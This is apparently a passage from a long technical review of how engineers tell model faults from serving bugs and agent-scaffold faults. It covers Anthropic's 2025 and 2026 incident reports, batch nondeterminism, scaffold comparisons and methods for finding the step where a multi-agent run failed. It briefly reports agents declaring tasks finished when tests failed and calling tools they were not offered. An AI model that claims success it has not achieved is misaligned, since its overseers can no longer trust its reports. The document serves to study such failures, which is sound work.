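A workaround for another problem had hidden the third bug for months. In December 2024, engineers found that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they fixed the precision problem. Removing it exposed the third bug, in which a fast, approximate method of finding the top k tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. The cause was a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.

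Only the foreign characters were distinctive. A dropped token usually leaves a sentence that reads normally, and answers from the wrong servers were just worse, so both errors look like ordinary variation in the quality of a model's answers.

Foreign characters alone are not enough to identify a serving fault. Tibo (2025), writing for OpenAI's Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that some Codex answers switched language mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean. The cause was a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the decoder to tokens that fit a required format, and it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. DeepSeek, however, reduced mixed Chinese and English output and stray characters by releasing a new version of its model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1-Terminus model with improved stability* (2025). This is only moderate evidence that the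 weights were responsible, because an upgrade can change many things at once.

### Why it looked random

Pooled complaints about Claude would have shown a changing mixture of faults, because the faults affected different models on different platforms and their rates rose and fell separately. Routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests tended to go there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Asking again is normally a good test for a random fault, but it would often have reached the same wrong server.

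Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake and still got the final answer right. The effects may also have been too small for an ordinary test to detect. Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right. The standard error of that score is about 0.9 percentage points. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests and ruins half of those answers would lower the score by less than 0.4 points. Even if 16% of requests went to servers where accuracy was 85%, the score would drop by only 0.8 points. Anthropic has since decided to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where the tests can detect routing faults.

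Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

The faults were easier to tell apart by platform, date and model than by the content of the answers. The foreign characters appeared only on Anthropic's own service, began on the day of a deployment, and stopped after engineers reversed it. For the compiler bug, the engineers wrote a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on an ordinary processor. They needed such a test because the bug appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size, the calculation that had run before it, and whether debugging tools were on.

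Engineers observed the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5 and had user reports consistent with it for Opus 3. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution, so it remains unclear whether that model was ever affected.

The Codex team, facing similar complaints, had less luck finding a culprit. It ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware and found that some older machines did slightly worse. A statistical analysis of which users kept coming back gave this some support, and the team removed the machines. It also found the language bug and several problems in the scaffold, but no single large fault. (When complaints about Claude Code led to another Anthropic postmortem in April 2026, the trail ended in the scaffold.)

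Operators can automate part of this work if they keep internal records, which customers don't have. *LLMRCA* (Tan, He and colleagues) combines performance measurements, logs and the path of each request through a system. On an application that answers questions from retrieved documents, the method ranked the right cause of a poor answer first in 92.86% of cases when all requests were of one type.

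### What 705 bug reports show

People who run open models on their own machines run into a different mix of faults. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 705 confirmed failures, drawn from 5,302 reports that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen had posted on the models' official GitHub pages before late April 2025. Two annotators labelled the symptom and cause of each failure. Crashes made up 61% of the failures and wrong output 34%. In the rest, the program froze or ran too slowly.

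According to the study, crashes point to infrastructure problems, while wrong output is a "distinctive signature" of defects in the tokenizer and related text processing. Readers can check this against the study's counts, since a cause that a symptom points to should be much more common among failures with that symptom than among failures in general.

| Cause | Share of all failures | Share of crashes | Share of wrong outputs |
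|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and infrastructure | 45% | 53% | 29% |
| User's configuration or usage | 26% | 24% | 29% |
| Data files and numerical precision | 12% | 11% | 15% |
| Tokenizer and text processing | 7% | 2% | 17% |
| Core algorithm | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Unknown | 3% | 4% | 0% |

Infrastructure faults cause 45% of all failures and 53% of crashes, so a crash is only weak evidence of an infrastructure fault.

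The tokenizer result is stronger. Of 51 tokenizer defects, 41 (80%) appeared as wrong output, but these explain only 17% of the 239 wrong outputs. A tokenizer defect is more than twice as likely when the output is wrong as it is across all failures, yet the user's environment and configuration are each still more likely causes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this in their detailed results, though the word "signature" suggests a stronger link. Freezing may be the best clue in their data, but there were only 19 cases. Problems with computing across several machines or chips caused 8 of them (42%), compared with 8% of all failures.

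The mix of symptoms also varied between model families. Llama users reported four times as many crashes as wrong outputs, whereas DeepSeek users reported nearly equal numbers, even though infrastructure and configuration caused most failures in both families. A table of symptoms and causes from one family might therefore mislead someone who used it to diagnose another. The sample also leans towards faults that people notice, because users report crashes on GitHub but probably don't report slightly worse answers, like most of those in Anthropic's case.

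### The same weights on another platform

If a fault lies in serving, it should disappear when someone runs the same weights properly elsewhere. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a comparison for Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2, using about 4,000 requests, many of which should lead the model to call a tool. The model made 1,286 valid calls on Moonshot's own service and 218 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models.

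The engineer who investigated suspected the chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact text that the model reads. Building that text outside vLLM and sending it straight to the model removed most of the failures. vLLM had been leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM had also discarded some usable tool calls because their labels were in a slightly unexpected format. Anyone who had tried only the second version might have thought the model was bad at using tools.

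After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000, but more than 300 calls were still invalid, some of them to tools that the request had not offered. Calling such tools is a weakness of the model itself, but Moonshot's service, which did better in the comparison, prevents these calls by restricting decoding to the tools on offer. A difference between platforms therefore does not show which one reflects the model's own behavior.

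Wrong decoding settings can be as damaging as bugs. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from April 2026, reports that misuse of these settings explained a significant portion of the strange benchmark scores users had reported. The company now publishes tests for particular serving faults. One uses mathematics problems with very long answers, because errors in stored intermediate results, or in weights compressed to save memory, may not show up in short answers.

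### Holding the sampling settings fixed

A second test changes only the temperature. *HalluHard* (2026) measured how often Claude Opus 4.5 made things up in long conversations. The rate was 60.0% at temperature zero and 59.6% at temperature one. Random sampling can't be the main source of these fabrications, since removing it did not lower the rate.

Outsiders can no longer run this test on many leading models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 reject the temperature setting. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), the company's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. This is worse than rejecting it, because an auditor who set the temperature to zero and still got varying answers could wrongly rule out sampling as the cause.

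### Why identical requests get different answers

The third test is to send exactly the same request many times. The answers can differ even at temperature zero, where the decoder makes no random choice. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that sending a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

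The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and common software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests at that moment.

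Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picked a different word in each run, and the texts diverged from there. The researchers ran four small models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a mathematics competition, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers change the score a lot. The variation disappeared with higher-precision arithmetic.

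*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical effects are significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. In the shop's case, "30" has a probability of 0.70 and "90" has 0.20, a gap too wide for rounding to reverse. If the assistant answered "90" at temperature zero, an engineer should look for a dropped token or a wrong page before suspecting batch sizes.

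Changing only the serving software confirms the explanation. Thinking Machines Lab repeated its test with calculations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, ran the same comparison with Gemma 4 on 70 prompts, each asking whether a document met a requirement. With several requests arriving at once, the output varied on 58 prompts under ordinary serving and on none with the fixed order. The fixed order made the run 18% longer.

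Commercial services mostly don't offer that option. Suzuki also sent the 70 prompts repeatedly to seven commercial models, each through two services. In all 14 combinations of model and service, the output varied on at least one prompt, and in 12 a verdict changed, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Most of the combinations ran with random sampling because they reject or ignore a temperature of zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it, but its full output still varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service and on 2 through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts all day and then changed one or two the next day under the same model name, so repeated requests on a single afternoon would have missed the change.

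This variation also makes it harder to test for other sources of failure. Two runs of GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's service gave different verdicts on about 10% of prompts, although the requests were identical. An engineer who changed an unrelated setting and reran the 70 prompts should expect about seven verdicts to change anyway.

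## Errors that come from the scaffold

A scaffold controls what a model reads and what happens to its output, so a fault in the scaffold often looks like a careless mistake by the model. Engineers can test for such a fault by running the same model in another scaffold. Researchers published many of these comparisons in 2026. They agree that scaffolds change how agents fail, but their estimates of how much the scaffold matters differ widely.

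### How each part of a scaffold fails

Most agent scaffolds run the same loop, which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) set out in *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional tasks. The scaffold assembles the context, meaning everything the model will read at this step, and calls the model. If the output is a final answer, the scaffold delivers it. If the output is a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. When the context grows too long, the scaffold compacts it by clearing old tool results, summarising earlier steps or cutting text off.

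Compaction can remove something the model still needs. *Harness-Bench* (2026) examined 237 runs of a DeepSeek model in a scaffold called Nanobot. In 38 of them, a compaction notice replaced a tool's result before the model had seen it. One agent kept rereading short stretches of source code and did not start writing its own code until the 46th request, a delay that someone unaware of the compaction would probably have blamed on the model.

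The scaffold can also carry out a tool request wrongly. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer, reports that when a Gemini model asked to scroll down by five clicks of the mouse wheel, the scaffold scrolled up by 600. A scaffold for Qwen3.5 silently dropped every tool call after the first. The researchers found these faults by comparing the model's requests with the actions the computer received. All six repetitions of the scrolling test failed before the repair and passed after it. The same comparison can also show that the error is the model's, as when a model described a triple-click but requested a double-click.

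Some errors occur when a model calls tools that the scaffold doesn't have. In *Harness-Bench*, a Qwen model made 69 calls to unavailable tools in the Goose scaffold and none in the same number of runs in another scaffold, OpenCode. OpenCode had the file-reading tool that the model tried to call, but Goose didn't. An annotator would probably label these calls as hallucinations by the model. That would be partly right, since the model kept making them after the first one failed, but the calls also depended on the scaffold.

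*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) collects bugs of this mixed kind from users' reports. In 23 of them, the model took a valid action that the scaffold could not coordinate, end or recover from. In another case, a user asked for a single database record and the agent fetched ten thousand. The scaffold put them all into the context, which made the next request too long for the model and crashed the agent. Either a narrower query or a limit on the length of tool results would have prevented the crash.

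Time limits can turn a right answer into a failure. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 found a bug, fixed it and computed the correct result, but the 45-minute limit expired before the answer was collected.

A scaffold without any bug can still cause failures by lacking a useful function. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the one before. All the models ran in the same simple scaffold, and on average they completed 51% of the chains. The researchers then added one step: after a failed request, the agent received a message that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work. Completion rose to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model, so the missing check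 mattered far more for some models than for others. (The check relied on hidden tests, which an ordinary scaffold would not have.)

### Fingerprints of three scaffolds

If each scaffold produced its own mix of failures whatever model it contained, an error profile could at least reveal a scaffold's influence. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report such "fingerprints". They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each of the six pairings attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once, and a set of rules sorted the failures into six categories. These are the counts for both models together:

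| Category | Meaning | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands-SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REASON | Stopped without declaring the task finished | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| VERIFY | Declared the task finished, but the tests failed | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| TIME | Reached the 15-minute limit | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| MAX_TURNS | Used up its 40 turns | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| HANG | The agent program failed to start or exited with an error | 4 | 5 | 11 |
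| ERROR | The test environment failed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 60 | 53 | 54 |

OpenHands-SDK has a recognisable profile. Every VERIFY failure came from it, and its counts were similar with both models. Goose and OpenCode are much harder to tell apart. REASON makes up 58% of the failures in both, although Vats and Golev describe Goose as dominated by REASON and OpenCode by time-outs and idle loops. Someone who saw a REASON failure and guessed Goose would be right in 35 cases out of 70.

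Goose had nine MAX_TURNS failures and OpenCode had none, but the testing software had no way to set a turn limit for OpenCode, so no OpenCode run could receive that label. Of the 96 OpenCode runs with a recorded number of turns, 20 reached 40 or more, and some of these would presumably have counted as MAX_TURNS under Goose's limit. The category therefore partly records which scaffolds had a limit. Vats and Golev acknowledge this and treat the missing limit as one of the differences they are studying, which is reasonable for comparing products but makes the category poor evidence about how the agents behave. Goose's failures also varied with the model. Eight of its nine MAX_TURNS cases came from MiniMax, and REASON accounted for 74% of its failures with Qwen but only 45% with MiniMax.

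The zeros for VERIFY may have a similar explanation. A run gets this label only if the agent calls a "finish" function. If the agent instead writes "done" in an ordinary message and stops, the run is labeled REASON. If runs in Goose and OpenCode usually end that way, their zeros don't support the paper's conclusion that OpenCode's claims of success can be trusted. Merging the two categories gives 58% for both Goose and OpenCode and 33% for OpenHands-SDK, so OpenHands-SDK would still stand out, though less sharply.

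The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It reports that MiniMax solved 38% of the tasks in Goose, which is 19 tasks, but its breakdown of failures lists 17 as solved. Four of the six pairings have gaps of one or two tasks. The labelling rules may explain the gaps, because they check for program errors and time-outs before success. A run that solved its task and then timed out could count as a success in one place and as TIME in the other. If so, up to six of the 167 runs counted as failures solved their tasks.

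Goose and OpenCode are far easier to tell apart by their usage records than by their error types. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.1 million.

Engineers normally know which scaffold they are running, so even a perfect way to identify it from the errors would rarely help them. They need to know whether a different scaffold would have prevented the failure. Here, changing the scaffold had little detectable effect on how many runs succeeded, though it had a much larger effect on how they ended. With the same model, the three scaffolds' pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and with only 50 tasks, most of the differences could be chance.

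### Running every model in every scaffold

Researchers need to test each model with each scaffold to learn whether failures follow the model, the scaffold or the combination. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with four models and four scaffolds, and repeated every task four times. One model could not process images and missed two of the six benchmarks, so comparisons across all six cover three models. The study includes 52,168 trajectories, counting some additional tests.

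Besides task scores, the researchers measured the valid completion rate. This is the share of runs that end normally and hand over something that can be graded, whether it is right or wrong. They then calculated an interaction residual for each pairing of a model m and a scaffold h:

residual = v(m, h) − v(m) − v(h) + v

Here v(m, h) is the completion rate of model m in scaffold h, v(m) is the model's average over all scaffolds, v(h) is the scaffold's average over all models, and v is the overall average. The model Kimi K2.7 averaged 77.2%, the scaffold Pi CLI averaged 81.0%, and the overall average was 79.0%. If the effects of model and scaffold simply added up, Kimi in Pi CLI would complete 77.2 + 81.0 − 79.0 = 79.2% of its runs. It completed 87.9%, so the residual is +8.7 points.

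| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | −1.2 | +7.9 | −3.4 | −3.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 | −5.1 | −3.7 | +8.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +6.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 | +3.2 |

Ten of the twelve residuals are larger than the choice of tasks would readily explain. The exceptions are MiniMax in DeepAgents and Kimi in Codex CLI. Kimi's +0.1 in Codex CLI is misleading because it is an average that includes −17.6 on a set of difficult software repairs and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, which tests long tasks with a lot of context. A residual also depends on what else is in the comparison. On the software repairs, adding the fourth model moved Kimi's residual in DeepAgents from −13.4 to −20.0, even though Kimi's own runs had not changed.

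LOCA-Bench provides an example of a failure caused by a particular pairing of model and scaffold. Kimi validly completed only 16.3% of its runs in DeepAgents, and most of the errors were time-outs. But DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 95.3% of its runs in DeepAgents, and Kimi completed 98.0% in Codex CLI, so neither a slow scaffold nor a model that can't manage long tasks explains the time-outs by itself. Replacing either the model or the scaffold would have prevented most of them, but an engineer could not have learned this from the time-outs alone.

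Runs can also end normally and achieve very little. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work, Kimi completed every run in Codex CLI but scored only 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode it completed 88% of its runs and scored 70.4. Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation in Kimi's reasoning. In 40.5% of the runs in Pi CLI, where Kimi also scored about 12, a response stated an intention to act but contained neither an action nor any text for the user. They found no such responses in OpenCode. Within Pi CLI, however, runs with such a response scored less than 1.3 points below runs without one, so the low scores must have come mostly from something else.

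Even a failure that turns up everywhere is hard to attribute unless models and scaffolds are crossed. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight pairings of model and scaffold on scientific research tasks. The same failure patterns appeared in all eight, and the researchers concluded that the weakness lies in the models. But each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight pairings used Claude Code. The patterns could also come from something the scaffolds share, such as the lack of an outside check on the agent's work. Fei and colleagues leave open whether a better scaffold could make up for the weakness, and the gains that Cuadron and Gupta got from a single message suggest that this is worth testing.

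### Why estimates of the scaffold's effect differ

In *Agents' Last Exam*, the choice of model affected pass rates much more than the choice of scaffold. When Sun and colleagues ran at least a dozen models in the scaffold OpenClaw, pass rates ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 percentage points. GPT-5.5's pass rate varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.7's varied by 7.2 points across three.

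*When Agents Fail* found the reverse on LOCA-Bench. Differences between scaffolds accounted for 67.2% of the variation in average success rates, differences between models for 9.4%, and interactions for the remaining 23.4%.

These results are compatible because the size of a spread depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. Sun and colleagues tested models ranging from the leading ones of the time to much weaker ones, but their scaffolds were all well engineered. Among the five best models in OpenClaw, the spread between models shrinks from 16.8 points to 7.0, about the same as the spread between scaffolds. The tasks matter too. LOCA-Bench fills the context with material, so how a scaffold manages context has a large effect. On VitaBench, a set of customer-service tasks in the same study, every pairing validly completed at least 98% of its runs, and the residuals were all below one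 point.

The effect also depends on how much of the work the scaffold does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examines a data-collection benchmark in which the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script containing no language model scored 96.8, so no analysis of these scores could reveal anything about the models. The grading was also flawed because it checked the format of the records but not their content. When the researchers let the models make the decisions and graded the content, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974.

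The findings would conflict if two teams tested the same models, scaffolds and tasks and got different ratios, or if someone treated either ratio as a general fact about agents. A reader can't tell from either ratio whether the model caused a particular failure.

Nadgir and colleagues doubt that the two effects can be cleanly separated at all. They tested agents on CORE-Bench, 39 tasks that involve running the code behind a published paper to reproduce a result. Two of their models and two of their scaffolds show the difficulty:

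| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% |

The effect of CORE-Agent depended on the model: moving from OpenCode to CORE-Agent raised Opus 4.6's accuracy by 17.9 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 33.3. GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode, but that probably explains little of the drop, because it scored 94.9% in Codex CLI at the same setting it had in CORE-Agent.

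The researchers' records suggest that the scaffold steered the model towards a method that often failed. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read the answer off a picture of a graph in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. When agents did this as a fallback, after abandoning the original code or giving up, they were right only about half the time. Nadgir and colleagues also sorted failures by cause, and all five in the category for fallbacks on pictures or web searches came from CORE-Agent. So did 14 of the 18 failures labelled as wrong metrics and computations, a category that sounds like a fault in the model's reasoning.

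Equal scores can also hide different failures. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because an agent's results vary even between identical runs. In *When Agents Fail*, MiniMax in OpenCode solved 62.8% of the difficult software repairs on an average attempt and 82.2% at least once in four attempts. Attributing the 12 differences to the scaffold would require several runs of each task in each scaffold.

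### When Claude Code seemed to get worse

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, complained that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API, which developers use to send requests directly to the models, was unaffected. The models and servers were working as before, whereas the company's September 2025 incident came from faults in serving.

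| Change | Active | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool; probably also faster use of customers' allowances |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort because, at the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Its tests had found that medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Almost any fault could produce that complaint, so its timing was more useful for diagnosis than its content. Users could also have tested whether the lower effort was the cause by raising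 the setting, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

A bug deleted the model's reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to make idle sessions faster and cheaper for users to resume. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept working with less and less record of its reasons.

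Complaints about forgetfulness and repetition fitted this fault well, since an agent without its earlier reasoning would behave that way. Complaints that usage allowances were running out unusually fast may have been an even better clue. Lower effort should use fewer tokens, so it could not easily explain faster consumption. Deleting reasoning could, because each deletion changed the earlier part of the conversation and the servers could no longer reuse their stored work on it. Anthropic believes that this caused the complaints about allowances. A taxonomy of wrong answers would have left these complaints out because they were about billing.

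The company still took more than a week to find and confirm the bug. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions that staff tested. The bug also overlapped with the lower effort setting for almost two weeks, so complaints from that period mixed the symptoms of both.

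The third change was an attempt to correct Opus 4.7's tendency to write at length through the scaffold. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. The line was released with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, after engineers had fixed the other two problems. Only this change could therefore have affected the new model, and anyone who sorted complaints by model and date could have ruled out the other two as causes of the complaints about Opus 4.7.

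Anthropic identified the line by ablation, removing lines from the prompt to measure what each contributed. It ran a broader set of tests than it had before the release. On one test, the length limit lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A 3% drop on one test among many could be chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic reversed the change immediately.

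According to Anthropic, the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing one line at a time can reveal a combination like that, but it can't reveal two lines that each cause the same harm on their own, as the old transcripts and the archived page do in the refund example.

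## Finding the decisive step in a failed agent run

A multi-step agent leaves a record of its run, so an investigator can look for the step where it went wrong instead of guessing from the final answer. In one run described in *DeFA*, a group of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. They answered five, but the right answer was six. A browsing agent had fetched a correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent working from that table left out *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, and included the film below it instead. Step 19 only passed on the wrong total.

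*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error in a failed run as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. An investigator has to name that error and the agent that made it. The answer key came from three experts, who spent 84 hours reading failed runs and judging what a correction would have done. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion.

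### Asking a model to read the record

The resulting benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of these, 126 are short runs by automatically generated teams of agents, with at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system that Microsoft researchers designed by hand, and some of them exceed 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o diagnose the runs in three ways. These are the average accuracies over both groups of runs, with and without the right answer to the original question:

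| Method | What the model reads | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | The whole record | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | One more step at a time, until it sees a mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | The whole record, then the half it suspects, and so on | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | Nothing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading everything helped the model compare the agents, but it had trouble picking out one step from such a long text. Going step by step was the most accurate way to find the step, though it was barely better than guessing. This method stops at the first apparent mistake, which may be one that the agents corrected later.

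Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 named the labelled step in 50.8% of the short runs tested and 35.7% of the long ones. *DeFA* maps which earlier results each step used before it chooses, and it named the right step in 52.7% of all 184 runs and the right agent in 72.3%.

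A small model's activations may contain more information about the faulty step than its answers do. When Zheng and colleagues asked a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model about the short runs, it identified the step at most 14.3% of the time. A simple classifier that read the model's activations found the step in 47.6% of the runs. However, the researchers had trained the classifier on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned which kinds of step the annotators tended to choose. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such activations separate root-cause steps from other steps only to a limited extent unless further training transforms them.

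### When wrong diagnoses still give the right total

An engineer deciding which agent to improve may not need every diagnosis to be right. On the Magentic-One runs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods most often attributed failure to the web-browsing agent, as did the human annotators. Two of the methods also matched the annotators' labels on the two agents most often at fault. The researchers conclude that their methods work better in aggregate than on single runs.

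This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one system in which the browsing agent caused the most failures. Always picking the browsing agent would also have ranked the right agent first, without examining any of the runs.

Whether individual mistakes cancel depends on their direction. Suppose two investigators each diagnose the same 100 failures, 60 caused by a search agent and 40 by a calculating agent.

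| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Search failures blamed on calculation | 20 | 30 |
| Calculation failures blamed on search | 20 | 0 |
| Right diagnoses | 60 | 70 |
| Total blamed on search | 60 | 30 |

Ann gets 40 runs wrong, but her mistakes cancel out and her total is exact. Ben is right more often, but his total would lead the engineer to the wrong agent. Diagnosing another thousand runs would not correct his total, because all his mistakes are in the same direction.

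Mistakes like Ben's are likely when an early error makes later steps look bad. If the search agent fetches the wrong page, every calculation based on it will look suspicious. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this "downstream contamination" and proposes a method that moves suspicion from later steps back to the steps they depended on.

Measuring such biases requires knowing where the fault really is. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted faults in runs where an agent makes several searches to answer a question. They corrupted one search, for example by replacing its results with irrelevant documents, and let the agent continue. One diagnostic method correctly located 91% of the faults planted in the first search but none of those in the second or third. It blamed the first search in 96% of all failures. A language model judge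 sometimes erred in the other direction, blaming the third search in 14 of the 43 runs whose fault was in the first. For faults in the second and third searches, the judge and a method that tried out repairs were right only 25% to 48% of the time, even though both had the correct answer to the question.

Planted faults can also be unusually easy to find, as they were in ordinary software. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains more than 12,000 runs with inserted errors. In the *DeFA* experiments, the model GLM-5.2 read each record all at once and found the right step in 17.9% of the Who&When runs but 69.7% of a sample from Who&When Pro. The new runs are also short, so planting may explain only part of the difference. *DeFA* found the right step in 80.3% of the runs in that sample but named the right type of error in only 41.0%. An investigator may therefore know where a run went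 wrong and still put the error in the wrong row of a profile.

### Running the task again

Agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice, and this variation can help with diagnosis. FAMAS, which Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, reruns a failed task 20 times and compares the failures with any successes. A language model first turns each record into a list of agents, actions and results, and groups together entries that mean the same thing. FAMAS then scores every action in the original run:

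score = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

K = ½ × [f / F + f / (f + p)]

Here f and p are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain the action, and F is the number of failed runs. Like the Ochiai formula, K is highest for an action that appears in every failure and no success. If 15 of the 21 runs failed, a badly worded search that appears in all 15 failures and one success has a K of 0.97, while a planning step that appears in every run has a K of 0.86. FAMAS also reduces the weight of a run in which the action occurs repeatedly.

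Of the other factors, β is the action's share of all the agent's actions, and γ is the share of the agent's runs that include the action. Each can at most double the score. α has a much larger effect. It depends on how often the action occurs in the original failed run, and with the published settings it is 1 for an action that occurs once and 7.6 for one that occurs twice. FAMAS is therefore well suited to agents that keep retrying something that doesn't work, but it could also give a high score to a harmless action that an agent repeats.

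In one case, agents had to find a volume calculated in a University of Leicester paper about feeding fish to a dragon. One agent searched with an inaccurate description at step 3 and again at step 21. A language model that read the log attributed the failure to a different step, where an agent had tried to open a file and the log contained the words "Error" and "file not found". Comparing several runs pointed to the search as the cause, because failed runs often contained it and successful runs typically used a better one.

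On Who&When, FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.6% of cases and the right action in 29.3%. GPT-4o's best results from reading the records were 54.6% and 19.7%. The action comparison slightly favours FAMAS, because one action can cover several steps, such as both bad searches in the dragon case. Each FAMAS diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, and *DeFA* has since done better without rerunning anything.

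Reruns help most when some of them succeed. If every run fails, p is zero and the second half of K equals 1 for every action, so K can't distinguish a fatal action from a routine one that appears just as often. FAMAS found the right action in only 2.2% of cases when the Tarantula formula replaced its own score. Ge and colleagues attribute this mainly to that formula's reliance on successful runs. Nobody deliberately changes anything between runs, so even a high score shows only that an action tends to accompany failure.

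### Changing a step and continuing

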